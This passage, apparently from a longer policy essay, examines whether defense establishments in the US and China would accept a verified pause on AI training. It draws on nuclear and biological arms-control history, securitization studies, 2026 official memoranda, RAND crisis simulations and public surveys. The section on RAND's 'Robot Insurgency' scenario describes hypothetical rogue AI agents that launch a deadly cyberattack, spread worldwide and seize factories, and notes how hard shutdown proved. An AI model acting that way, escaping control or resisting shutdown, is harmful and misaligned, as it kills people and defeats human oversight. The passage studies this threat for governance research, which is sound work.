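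Laird wanted to keep only enough research and testing for defense and to guard against technological surprise. The armed forces don't seem to have valued the related stock of toxins highly either. When officials reviewed it that December, the Joint Chiefs thought only one agent, which incapacitated people, deserved more research. Opinion wasn't unanimous. In 1964, a retired general who had run the biological program claimed that spreading bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter such an invasion.

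In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned possession of biological weapons but had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Nixon's order still allowed work on offensive uses where defensive research required it, and the CIA violated the ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks that such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet program. But the CIA's stock became public only in 1975, so it can't explain why the Soviet Union cheated in the convention's first years. The Soviet violation was serious, but it didn't threaten America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the United States could tolerate being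 wrong about Soviet compliance.

### What made military support possible

Five conditions recur in these cases, though not in all of them.

| Condition | Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Comprehensive Test Ban, 1995–1999 | Biological weapons, 1969–1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low marginal military value | Yes: the Chiefs did not want the largest warheads | Yes: officials expected no need to test once Stockpile Stewardship was ready | Yes: nuclear weapons already deterred an attack |
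| Reciprocity | Yes | Yes, on paper: the treaty never entered into force | No in 1969, and only on paper from 1972 |
| Substitute activity | Underground tests | Stockpile Stewardship | Defensive research |
| A way back | 90 days' notice and readiness to test | Safeguard F and a basic ability to test | Weak: the United States destroyed its stocks but kept its expertise |
| Confidence in detection | Fairly high | Partial: very small tests might escape | Low |

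Low military value and a substitute are the only conditions present in every case where armed forces accepted a restraint. The restraints they resisted help show which of the two matters more. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee offered a substitute for the hydrogen bomb, and the Joint Chiefs still refused. The 1952 proposal to postpone the first test offered fairly good detection of violations and a quick way to resume, but no military leader sponsored it. In both cases the armed forces placed a high value on the weapon. A substitute, good detection and a way to resume seem to help only when the armed forces don't badly want what they are giving up, and a late pause would come when they want AI most.

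In 1963 the Chiefs claimed only that the Soviet Union couldn't gain much from the tests they missed, not that they could catch every violation. Clinton's advisers took a similar view of very small explosions. An armed force can tolerate mediocre monitoring if the other side would gain little from undetected cheating, but even excellent monitoring may not satisfy it if one missed violation could decide a war.

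The Chiefs judged the 1963 treaty after the president's negotiators had finished it, and the comprehensive ban followed a halt to testing that Congress had already imposed. Opposing either treaty would have meant a public fight with the president, so some of the Chiefs' support may reflect loyalty more than conviction. Sessions raised a similar doubt about the laboratory directors, who worked for the executive branch. The safeguards let the Chiefs support the president and still obtain something for their own institutions.

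### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Kennedy could promise the American nuclear laboratories a vigorous program because the government provided most of their money and decided what they worked on. The companies that train the leading AI models have investors and customers, so a defense ministry could not accept a pause on their behalf, and a promise of defense research might not replace the business they lost.

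Nuclear explosions had almost no commercial use, yet even that complicated the bargaining over test bans. Kennedy had to assure senators that work on peaceful nuclear explosives would continue, and in 1995 China asked for the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions under a total ban. AI, by contrast, is already useful across the economy, a point critics of the nuclear comparison often make, according to Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance.

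Software is also easier to copy than a warhead. A spy who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, factories and missiles, but a stolen AI model is ready to run on suitable computers. A government could therefore honor a ban on training and still gain a more capable model by theft. The test bans didn't face that problem, because reading another country's test results was not a violation.

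Detecting an AI violation may be the hardest part. An atmospheric nuclear test leaves radioactive debris that instruments can detect thousands of miles away. A training run happens inside a building where permitted work may also be under way, and there is no natural boundary between permitted and banned work like the one between explosions above and below ground. In 1963 the Chiefs called a right to withdraw on 90 days' notice a satisfactory means of escape, but in a late AI pause 90 days could be most of the breakout time.

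Hatz argues that the history is useful despite such differences, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because a hidden program can be small, its laboratories can look like ordinary ones, and defensive research can resemble offensive research. Commercial secrecy also makes monitoring harder. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the biological weapons convention, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and partly to protect confidential business information.

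## How American and Chinese officials describe advanced AI

Officials in Washington and Beijing want advanced AI more than the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapons they accepted limits on. How these officials describe the technology affects whether they see a pause as protection or surrender.

### Threats to nations and threats to humanity

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two founders of securitization theory, developed the idea of macrosecuritization in a 2009 article. The term describes claims about one overarching threat, under which people arrange their smaller conflicts. During the Cold War, for example, governments on several continents treated local quarrels as parts of a single contest between communism and the free world. Each side saw the other as a danger to something larger than any state but smaller than humanity. A pause on AI needs a different version, in which the United States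 and China both see the same technology as a danger to everyone.

Such claims are hard to sustain. Drawing on Buzan and Wæver, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest a reason in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A state or civilization can strengthen its sense of identity by defining itself against a clear outsider, but humanity has none. Humanity also has no government, so the great powers have to agree among themselves to act on its behalf.

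In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears studied why states usually don't do enough to reduce threats to all of humanity. His cases were the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, the campaign to prohibit them, nuclear winter, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. In each case, people with a reasonable claim to authority had warned of such a threat. Sears counted a case as a failure when states didn't do enough to reduce the danger.

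He found that the main cause of failure was a competing description, in which a rival threatened the nation. After 1945 some scientists and officials argued for international control of atomic energy, but American and Soviet leaders came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. Governments had at least partial success with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

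Language about humanity may not have caused those successes. No army badly wanted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the nuclear powers kept their own weapons when they agreed to stop other states from acquiring them. Governments may talk about humanity mainly when their military interests allow it, in which case the language is partly a result of those interests. Sears's thesis is also difficult to use to predict harm, because his definition of failure already includes inadequate action. A critic of national-security language therefore has to show separately that the language caused the inaction.

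Biological weapons further complicate the thesis, because they show that national-security reasoning doesn't always prevent restraint. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their programs because of national-security calculations and only then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive program fits that order.

### Twenty-five American texts

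Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how Americans with influence over public debate describe AI. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN, and the New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", counted how often each code appeared, and recorded which codes appeared together.

Officials can describe AI as a security issue in threat language or risk language. Officials who use threat language identify an enemy, stress urgency and ask for exceptional measures. Those who use risk language describe possible harms with many causes, without needing to identify an enemy, and ask for monitoring, safety margins and rules.

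Threat language and risk language came from different parts of the government. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20% of the codes and "militarization" less than 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up about 11% and "regulation" about 3%. That report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the party in power mattered, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's. They left the question open, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was closer to risk language.

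Their counts of codes that appeared together contain a pattern that matters for a late pause.

| | Appeared with "catastrophic" | Appeared with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| "Control" | 41 | 13 |
| "Regulation" | 19 | 1 |
| "Security" | 29 | 25 |
| "Militarization" | 0 | 18 |

Writers who discussed adversaries tended to discuss military matters and almost never regulation, while those who discussed catastrophe talked about control and regulation. The codes for catastrophe and militarization never overlapped. Anyone trying to persuade a defense ministry to accept a late pause would have to argue that losing control of an AI system is a military problem, an argument missing from these texts.

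The scientific and technical texts mostly described threats to humanity as a whole. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced three statements that warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count these three statements as American discourse, which is questionable because Chinese scientists signed them too.

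The study traces threat language to great-power rivalry and the outlook of defense institutions. Risk language comes from agencies that already have rules and routines for managing hazards, and language about humanity comes largely from scientists who see the danger as global.

The researchers expect threat language to encourage states to militarize AI, spend more on racing, and take less care. In an extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centers. But they also describe national measures that protect everybody. A government that fears AI-made biological weapons might force developers to limit what their models can do in biology. One that fears Chinese spies might make companies guard their models more closely, which would also keep the models from terrorists. The researchers conclude that what officials say they are protecting matters less than how they describe the threat and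 what they do about it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to handle AI through ordinary policy and risk management. This advice fits testing and reporting rules better than a pause. They think a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. A halt to training would be at least as demanding, so its supporters may need to frame AI as a matter of survival, even though doing so also helps people who want to race to build it.

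A study of this kind can identify attempts at securitization but can't establish whether an audience accepted them. The counts partly reflect each text's subject. "Militarization" made up almost 44% of the codes in a Congressional Research Service report, but that report was about AI and national security. A word like "control" can refer to losing control of a machine or to export controls. The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves, and their material ends in 2024. Public texts can also mislead about policy, as Truman's 1950 statement on the hydrogen bomb did.

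### "Situational Awareness" and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) is one of the few technical texts in the study that treat a rival state as the main danger. Aschenbrenner had a professional interest in the subject as the founder of an AI investment firm. He expected AI systems to begin automating AI research within a few years, leading quickly to superintelligence, and he expected the government to take over the work.

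Aschenbrenner's essay contains nearly everything securitization theory would lead a reader to expect. He described the free world as under threat, with the United States as its defender and China as the enemy. He argued that time was short and called for a state project far outside normal politics. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". His greatest worry was that China or another adversary would steal a system on the verge of automating AI research.

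One critic compared the essay with the failures Sears had studied. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Only one of his seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to a danger AI itself posed to humanity, and three others described the race with China.

The critic's main complaint was that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause almost without argument. He claimed that the United States couldn't pause because of the national-security stakes, and that AI should be treated as a national-security matter because a pause was impossible. His own forecast also made a pause look easier than he allowed. If superintelligence requires an enormous state project, few countries can build it, and they can give it up by not spending money they haven't yet committed. No country would have to surrender an existing weapon, whereas the Soviet Union objected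 to the Baruch Plan partly because the United States already had the bomb.

That last argument is strong for an early pause, but it gets weaker as armed forces come to depend on AI.

The critic also doubted that a government could use a lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be a year or two ahead so that it could spend perhaps six months making superintelligence safe. But the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist.

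Readers who replied to the critic accepted part of this. One agreed that Aschenbrenner hadn't considered the alternatives properly, but thought his strategy was still more likely to be right. Another thought the real disagreement was about engineering. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers can learn to control a superintelligence, possibly within months, so he expects a lead to make AI safer. Somebody who thinks the problem will take decades would expect a two-year lead to help very little.

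Other readers objected that the critic had relied on Sears without explaining why governments would ever see AI as a threat to humanity. One expected Republicans to dismiss AI safety unless national-security officials vouched for it. The critic answered that even if appeals to humanity failed, national-security language would be a bad fallback, because it could also displace ordinary safety rules.

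The American documents of 2026 partly test that exchange, because a Republican administration has now put AI at the center of its national-security policy. The administration has adopted the language of a race but less of Aschenbrenner's alarm about losing control.

### The American memoranda of 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on January 9. He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote about adversaries, the enemy and an arms race but did not name any country.

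He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers or operators intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he complained about ideological "tuning", so he may have had more than one problem in mind. Either way, he weighed the risk of disaster against the gains from racing without estimating either. The same comparison decided the leader's choice in the earlier worked example.

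His practical instructions may matter more than his phrases. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. The armed forces would notice a pause within weeks, because the next model wouldn't arrive. He also launched seven "pace-setting projects", one of which aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". If that project succeeded even partly, it would shorten the delay that Fearon and Mueller expect before armed forces can use new AI, which would also shorten the breakout time.

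In June, Trump signed a broader document that also covers the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The word "enduring" is awkward for supporters of a late pause. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that the country could use up on safety, but a government that wants to keep its lead has no obvious time to do that.

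*Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the change from Biden's policy as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organization EPIC, dismisses Trump's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

Trump did include some requirements that bear on loss of control. Agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, he used risk language about AI systems and threat language about foreign states.

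If testers found that nobody could reliably monitor or correct the next generation of models, a cautious official could cite the requirement to argue that Trump's own policy ruled out adopting them. But the policy regulates what the agencies use, so a company could still train the models.

He also ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, including foreign governance and policy. He wanted this information to counter threats, but a president would also need much of it to judge whether China was complying with a pause.

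### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He told reporters that artificial intelligence was "like fake news" (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*).

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the order in full, reported that Trump hoped to improve the public's view of AI. Many Americans blame AI for higher electricity prices and lost jobs, and 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails. In the order, Trump wrote optimistically about creativity, science and "limitless opportunities", and he did not mention an enemy.

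Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and many of them use the word as a warning. Trump used it as a compliment. His order gave the new term, "super intelligence", the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition is broad enough that it could include an email spam filter.

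The new vocabulary could confuse negotiations. American diplomats would struggle to propose a ban on superintelligence if their own government used the term for software in everyday office use. They would have to define the banned systems another way, perhaps by the computing power used to train them.

The order changed no existing rule. Trump exempted regulations, contracts and grants already in force, and asked his science adviser to propose within 60 days a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use stayed the same.

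The Pentagon applied the order to its own AI office on November 13. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Stanley, as saying that its mission is to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, existing programs, solicitations and partnerships continued unchanged. The department announced a logo, a web address and social media accounts but no new money. In July, it had already awarded an $821 million task order for work on one of the office's programs, the War Data Platform.

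The office did become less open. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that its new website named only two officials, Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. Secrecy is one of the exceptional measures that securitization theorists watch for, but an untidy reorganization could explain this just as well.

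Military superiority, even in every domain, falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Stanley may have meant no more by his phrase than earlier Pentagon officials did when they promised to stay ahead. But a Chinese planner can't be sure of that and has good reasons to assume the worst.

### What Chinese officials mean by "controllable"

Chinese leaders have linked AI to national security since at least 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition.

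In a 2021 article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology, the party's concern for its own rule, and competition with the United States encouraged this. Zeng also thought that the security language could undermine some of China's goals for AI.

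His account shows that leaders use much of their security talk to get their own officials to act, and that it is not mainly a message to a rival. Hegseth's January memorandum has a similar purpose, since he used it to tell his own commanders to remove obstacles.

Chinese texts often use the word "controllable", which has two meanings. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, meaning that people should be able to manage it. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. But he also called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning that foreigners couldn't cut off the supply. An American negotiator who knew only the first meaning would misjudge how much China might give up to keep AI under control.

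Chinese officials have gone further than American officials in writing about loss of control over AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published a revised AI safety framework that added a principle on preventing AI from escaping human control. The framework is not legally binding, so it is weaker evidence than a restriction on Chinese developers would be.

Chinese statements about military AI are mixed. Officials wrote in the 2019 defense white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Diplomats were more cautious in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which urged states, especially the major powers, to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. In July 2025 an article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, called for ethical and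 legal research on humanoid combat robots, partly because they might kill indiscriminately.

The diplomats and commanders probably differ in tone partly because they had different audiences. The diplomats were addressing foreign governments, which China would like to restrain, while Xi was telling his own armed forces what to build. Chinese officials also publish most of their texts after the leadership has settled its position, so any dispute between the army and the civilian ministries is harder to see than the American dispute between Oppenheimer's committee and the Joint Chiefs.

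Chinese officials regularly describe American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as an attempt to hold the country back, and they hear American calls to slow down AI in that context. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' progress. Officials who hold that view can easily see a proposed pause as another way to keep China behind, especially if the terms preserve an American lead. The Chinese scientists who signed the joint statements with Western colleagues evidently do not see the idea only that way.

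### Protecting a lead and protecting development

American officials wrote in 2026 mainly about protecting a lead, using words such as "dominance", "overmatch" and "advantage". They said less about any particular danger to the country's survival. This makes a pause harder to defend than it would be if they feared a specific attack. A mutual halt might remove the danger of attack, but even a perfectly verified halt threatens a lead, because the other side may use the time to catch up.

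Chinese officials write more about protecting the country's development, its independence from foreign suppliers and the party's rule. A halt would directly threaten development and independence, but it might help preserve the party's rule, since a party that wants to control information and political life has reason to fear a system that nobody can control. Chinese leaders could therefore come to favor limits on AI for reasons that have little to do with protecting humanity.

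Neither Hegseth nor Trump named China in their January and June memoranda, although the 2019 commission had mentioned it hundreds of times. The omission makes diplomacy slightly easier, because a president can negotiate with a country that his strategy doesn't call the enemy. We can infer little from it about the views of Trump's officials, especially since both memoranda have classified annexes.

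The two governments sound most alike when they discuss suppliers. Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces rely on. Xi wants AI technology that no foreign government can deny to China. Some proposals for verifying a pause involve devices in chips that could limit what the chips' owners do, and both governments have already described that kind of outside control as a danger.

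## What crisis simulations and surveys show

Officials choose their words for an audience, so a strategy memorandum is a poor guide to what its author would recommend in a crisis. Several organizations have tried to study crisis decisions through tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of leaders, hear about an invented event and decide what to do. Some players had held jobs like the ones they were playing.

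The organizers have mostly published what players argued about and have seldom reported how often players chose each course, so nobody can say how often they paused AI development. The exercises are more useful as a record of what pushed people toward restraint or away from it.

### A game that starts with a race

Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues turned Intelligence Rising, a free-form exercise from 2018, into a more structured game in 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it typically has four teams, some playing governments such as the United States and China and others playing companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. Every team is trying to develop radically transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power. The rules therefore create a race, and the players have to find their own way out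 of it.

In most crisis simulations, the AI companies raced each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the developers have grown more concerned about this over time.

This is the preventive attack that Fearon's model predicts, and a visible lead provokes it. But the game is weak evidence for the model, because a team risks little by attacking a data center, whereas a real government would risk a nuclear war.

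The findings also depend on the memories of three lead facilitators, whom an independent party questioned about what they had learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators had watched far more of these games than anyone else, but they had also spent years thinking about AI races, and people tend to remember the sessions that confirm what they already suspected.

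### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises start from a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that little else in the world has changed. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Over two hours, the players receive two briefings, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response.

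Girven, who works on RAND's simulation series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario closest to a late pause. In the first briefing, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that it has already reached artificial general intelligence and asks the government for direct support.

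Players who worried mainly about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up American work. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All the players had read the same briefing, and their recommendations differed because they ranked the two dangers differently. In the earlier worked example, the leader's choice likewise depended on their estimate of the risk of disaster.

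Some players also thought that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage, and they took aggressive options more seriously, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. They thought there was little time, and their recommendations would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. In securitization theory these are called exceptional measures, and the players wanted them in order to go faster.

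Players often suggested helping American companies with capital, looser energy rules, and access to sensitive or even classified data. This support falls well short of nationalization, but a government that had given a company its secrets would probably also want a say in who worked there and who could use the finished model.

Players also wanted to know whether China could really reach its goal in a year and whether the American company had really reached it. Checking such claims is different from checking compliance with a treaty, although both require people who can evaluate a frontier model quickly. A president who can't tell whether his own country's leading company has built artificial general intelligence is in a poor position to negotiate over a Chinese system.

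### When the attacker might be a machine

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a loss-of-control scenario they ran four times from spring 2025. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who did it. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking control of factories.

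Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait and work closely with it on network security at the same time.

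An AI disaster could therefore make restraint easier, as many advocates of a pause expect, or much harder, depending on how quickly investigators identified the cause. The first week after a disaster might resemble the first week of this scenario, when China was still a suspect and players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them more aggressive. American forces might already have moved by the time investigators cleared China.

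Smith and colleagues drew a practical lesson from the players, who wanted the government to invest in analyzing and attributing AI-enabled attacks. An agreement between the two governments to report serious incidents to each other would serve a similar purpose if each believed the other's reports.

The cooperation in this scenario was also narrower than a pause. Players wanted China's help to contain agents that were already loose, which doesn't require anyone to stop training new models. They also wanted the government to get better at analyzing AI, possibly through partnerships with AI companies, where most of the talent works. An official could work with China to shut down infected networks and, without contradiction, approve more money for American developers.

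The players also found that they could not easily shut anything down. They doubted that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or had a way to switch them off, and private companies owned most of what they wanted to control. Some wanted physical shutdown switches, and in two of the exercises others raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government that learns during a crisis that it cannot easily shut machines down has a reason to seek more control over AI companies afterward, whether or not it supports a pause.

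### Exercises outside Washington

RAND has also used the format for other dangers and other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on a series of exercises about AI and biological threats. The resulting proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, earlier warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. These resemble the fourth of the Joint Chiefs' 1963 safeguards, which was better monitoring. A defense ministry could support all these proposals with or without a pause.

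*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each with policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. They are the right people to ask about Europe's response, but a pause would depend mainly on Washington and Beijing.

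On March 26, 2025, the Canadian government took part in a one-day meeting in Ottawa of about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five possible futures for 2030 that the participants considered. In one, AI progress had stalled. In another, AI was more advanced but mostly under its users' control, while society had become vulnerable. The other three involved superintelligence: two or more systems that people could control, a single system that people could control, and one or more systems that nobody could control.

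One recommendation was that governments prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the risk tolerable. Participants also raised arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers and "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", an idea close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. So people who work on security can discuss both a halt and deterrence in the same meeting.

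I give this result limited weight as evidence about defense ministries. The Ottawa workshop had no teams, moves or winners, so participants never had to choose between a halt and a military lead. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the report, and the participants did not necessarily agree with all of it. Canada also has much less to lose from a halt than the United States, which would give up a lead.

### What the exercises leave out

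China is the most important player missing from RAND's published exercises. Every participant plays an American official, and the organizers decide in advance what China does. When some players proposed an entente, nobody could turn it down, demand better terms, or accept and then cheat. The exercises therefore offer evidence about whether American advisers might propose a deal, but not about whether China would accept it or comply.

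Few of the players were commanders either. The profile of participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs shows how much the groups differed.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at those levels. Several military officials took part, but most of the serving government participants were civil servants. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had just one. Any difference between the officials' advice and the other players' would have been the most useful result for predicting what a defense establishment would do, but Smith and colleagues report the discussions together.

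Players also volunteered. RAND looked for people whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, and some invitees recommended others. A general who thinks rogue AI is science fiction is unlikely to spend two hours playing a game about it, but he might well be in the room when a president has to decide.

The organizers' assumptions also affect players' choices. Smith and colleagues emphasized loss of control because of its potential size, and in the second briefing players learn for certain that a rogue AI is responsible. Real officials would probably get a disputed intelligence assessment. RAND's funders for this work include philanthropies concerned about AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. A scenario in which a lost race led to a lost war might have produced more support for acceleration, but neither result would be evidence of which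 scenario is more likely.

This dependence is unusually clear in a game run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One version assumes an American president who is far more worried about AI and more competent than players expect a real one to be, and who leads an international agreement to pause. Another assumes that China's leaders are competent and alarmed, and find both extinction and American dominance unacceptable. These versions are useful for exploring how a pause might work once leaders want one, but not how leaders come to want one. After one session, a player thought the Chinese side had been too timid and could have done better by pushing for a deal early, which is what a trailing state should do according to the race models.

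Six groups that hear the same story from the same organizers provide much less information than six separate crises would. Even if the groups were fully independent, four is a small sample. If half of all possible groups would recommend cooperating with China, four groups in a row would still do so about 6% of the time, and readers might then conclude that officials nearly always cooperate.

A better experiment would run one scenario many times and change a single fact between runs, such as the size of the American lead or the quality of inspection. RAND's team adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, but only to sharpen the discussion. Without such an experiment, there is little experimental evidence on whether trusted verification would change officials' minds.

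### What the public says about slowing down

Surveys include far more people than crisis simulations do. Most US respondents favor caution about AI, but the size of that majority depends on what the question asks them to give up.

In 2025, Gallup polled people about AI safety rules on behalf of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which campaigns for American technological leadership. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled people about superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute, which also favors regulation, mentioned China in a 2024 poll.

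| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025, about 3,100 American adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 American adults | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built | 64% chose one of these |
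| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, about 1,000 American voters | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |

In all three surveys, more respondents favored caution than the alternative, but the margin was smaller when the alternative was beating China. The comparison is rough because the surveys also differed in year, sample and subject. In the Gallup survey, about four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and a lead, and they did not have to choose between the two in any of these questions.

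The wording of the 2024 question is especially favorable to supporters of a pause. In the cautious option, the United States uses its lead to stop everyone else, so a respondent could choose it without accepting parity with China. The same respondent might reject a late pause that bound both countries while American intelligence agencies admitted they might miss a violation. The 71% in the Quinnipiac poll who preferred stricter guardrails were also answering an easier question than whether to accept such a pause.

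AI researchers are more divided than the public. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 35% said a slower pace of global AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one. The question was about global progress, so it left out the hardest part of the problem, the worry that a rival will carry on. The survey is also three years old, and researchers may have changed their minds as the systems improved.

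No one appears to have published a survey on whether a representative sample of serving officers, in the United States or China, would accept a verified pause. Researchers have asked American officers whether they trust AI-enabled weapons, but an officer can distrust a weapon and still want his own side to have it first. A useful survey would vary what officers were told about how far ahead their country was, how likely inspectors were to catch a violation, and how likely the next system was to disobey its operators. It would also include a question about what they would want in return for a pause, because the Joint Chiefs supported a test ban with safeguards in 1963 but would probably have said no a few months earlier if the question hadn't mentioned safeguards.

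## State control of AI companies in 2026

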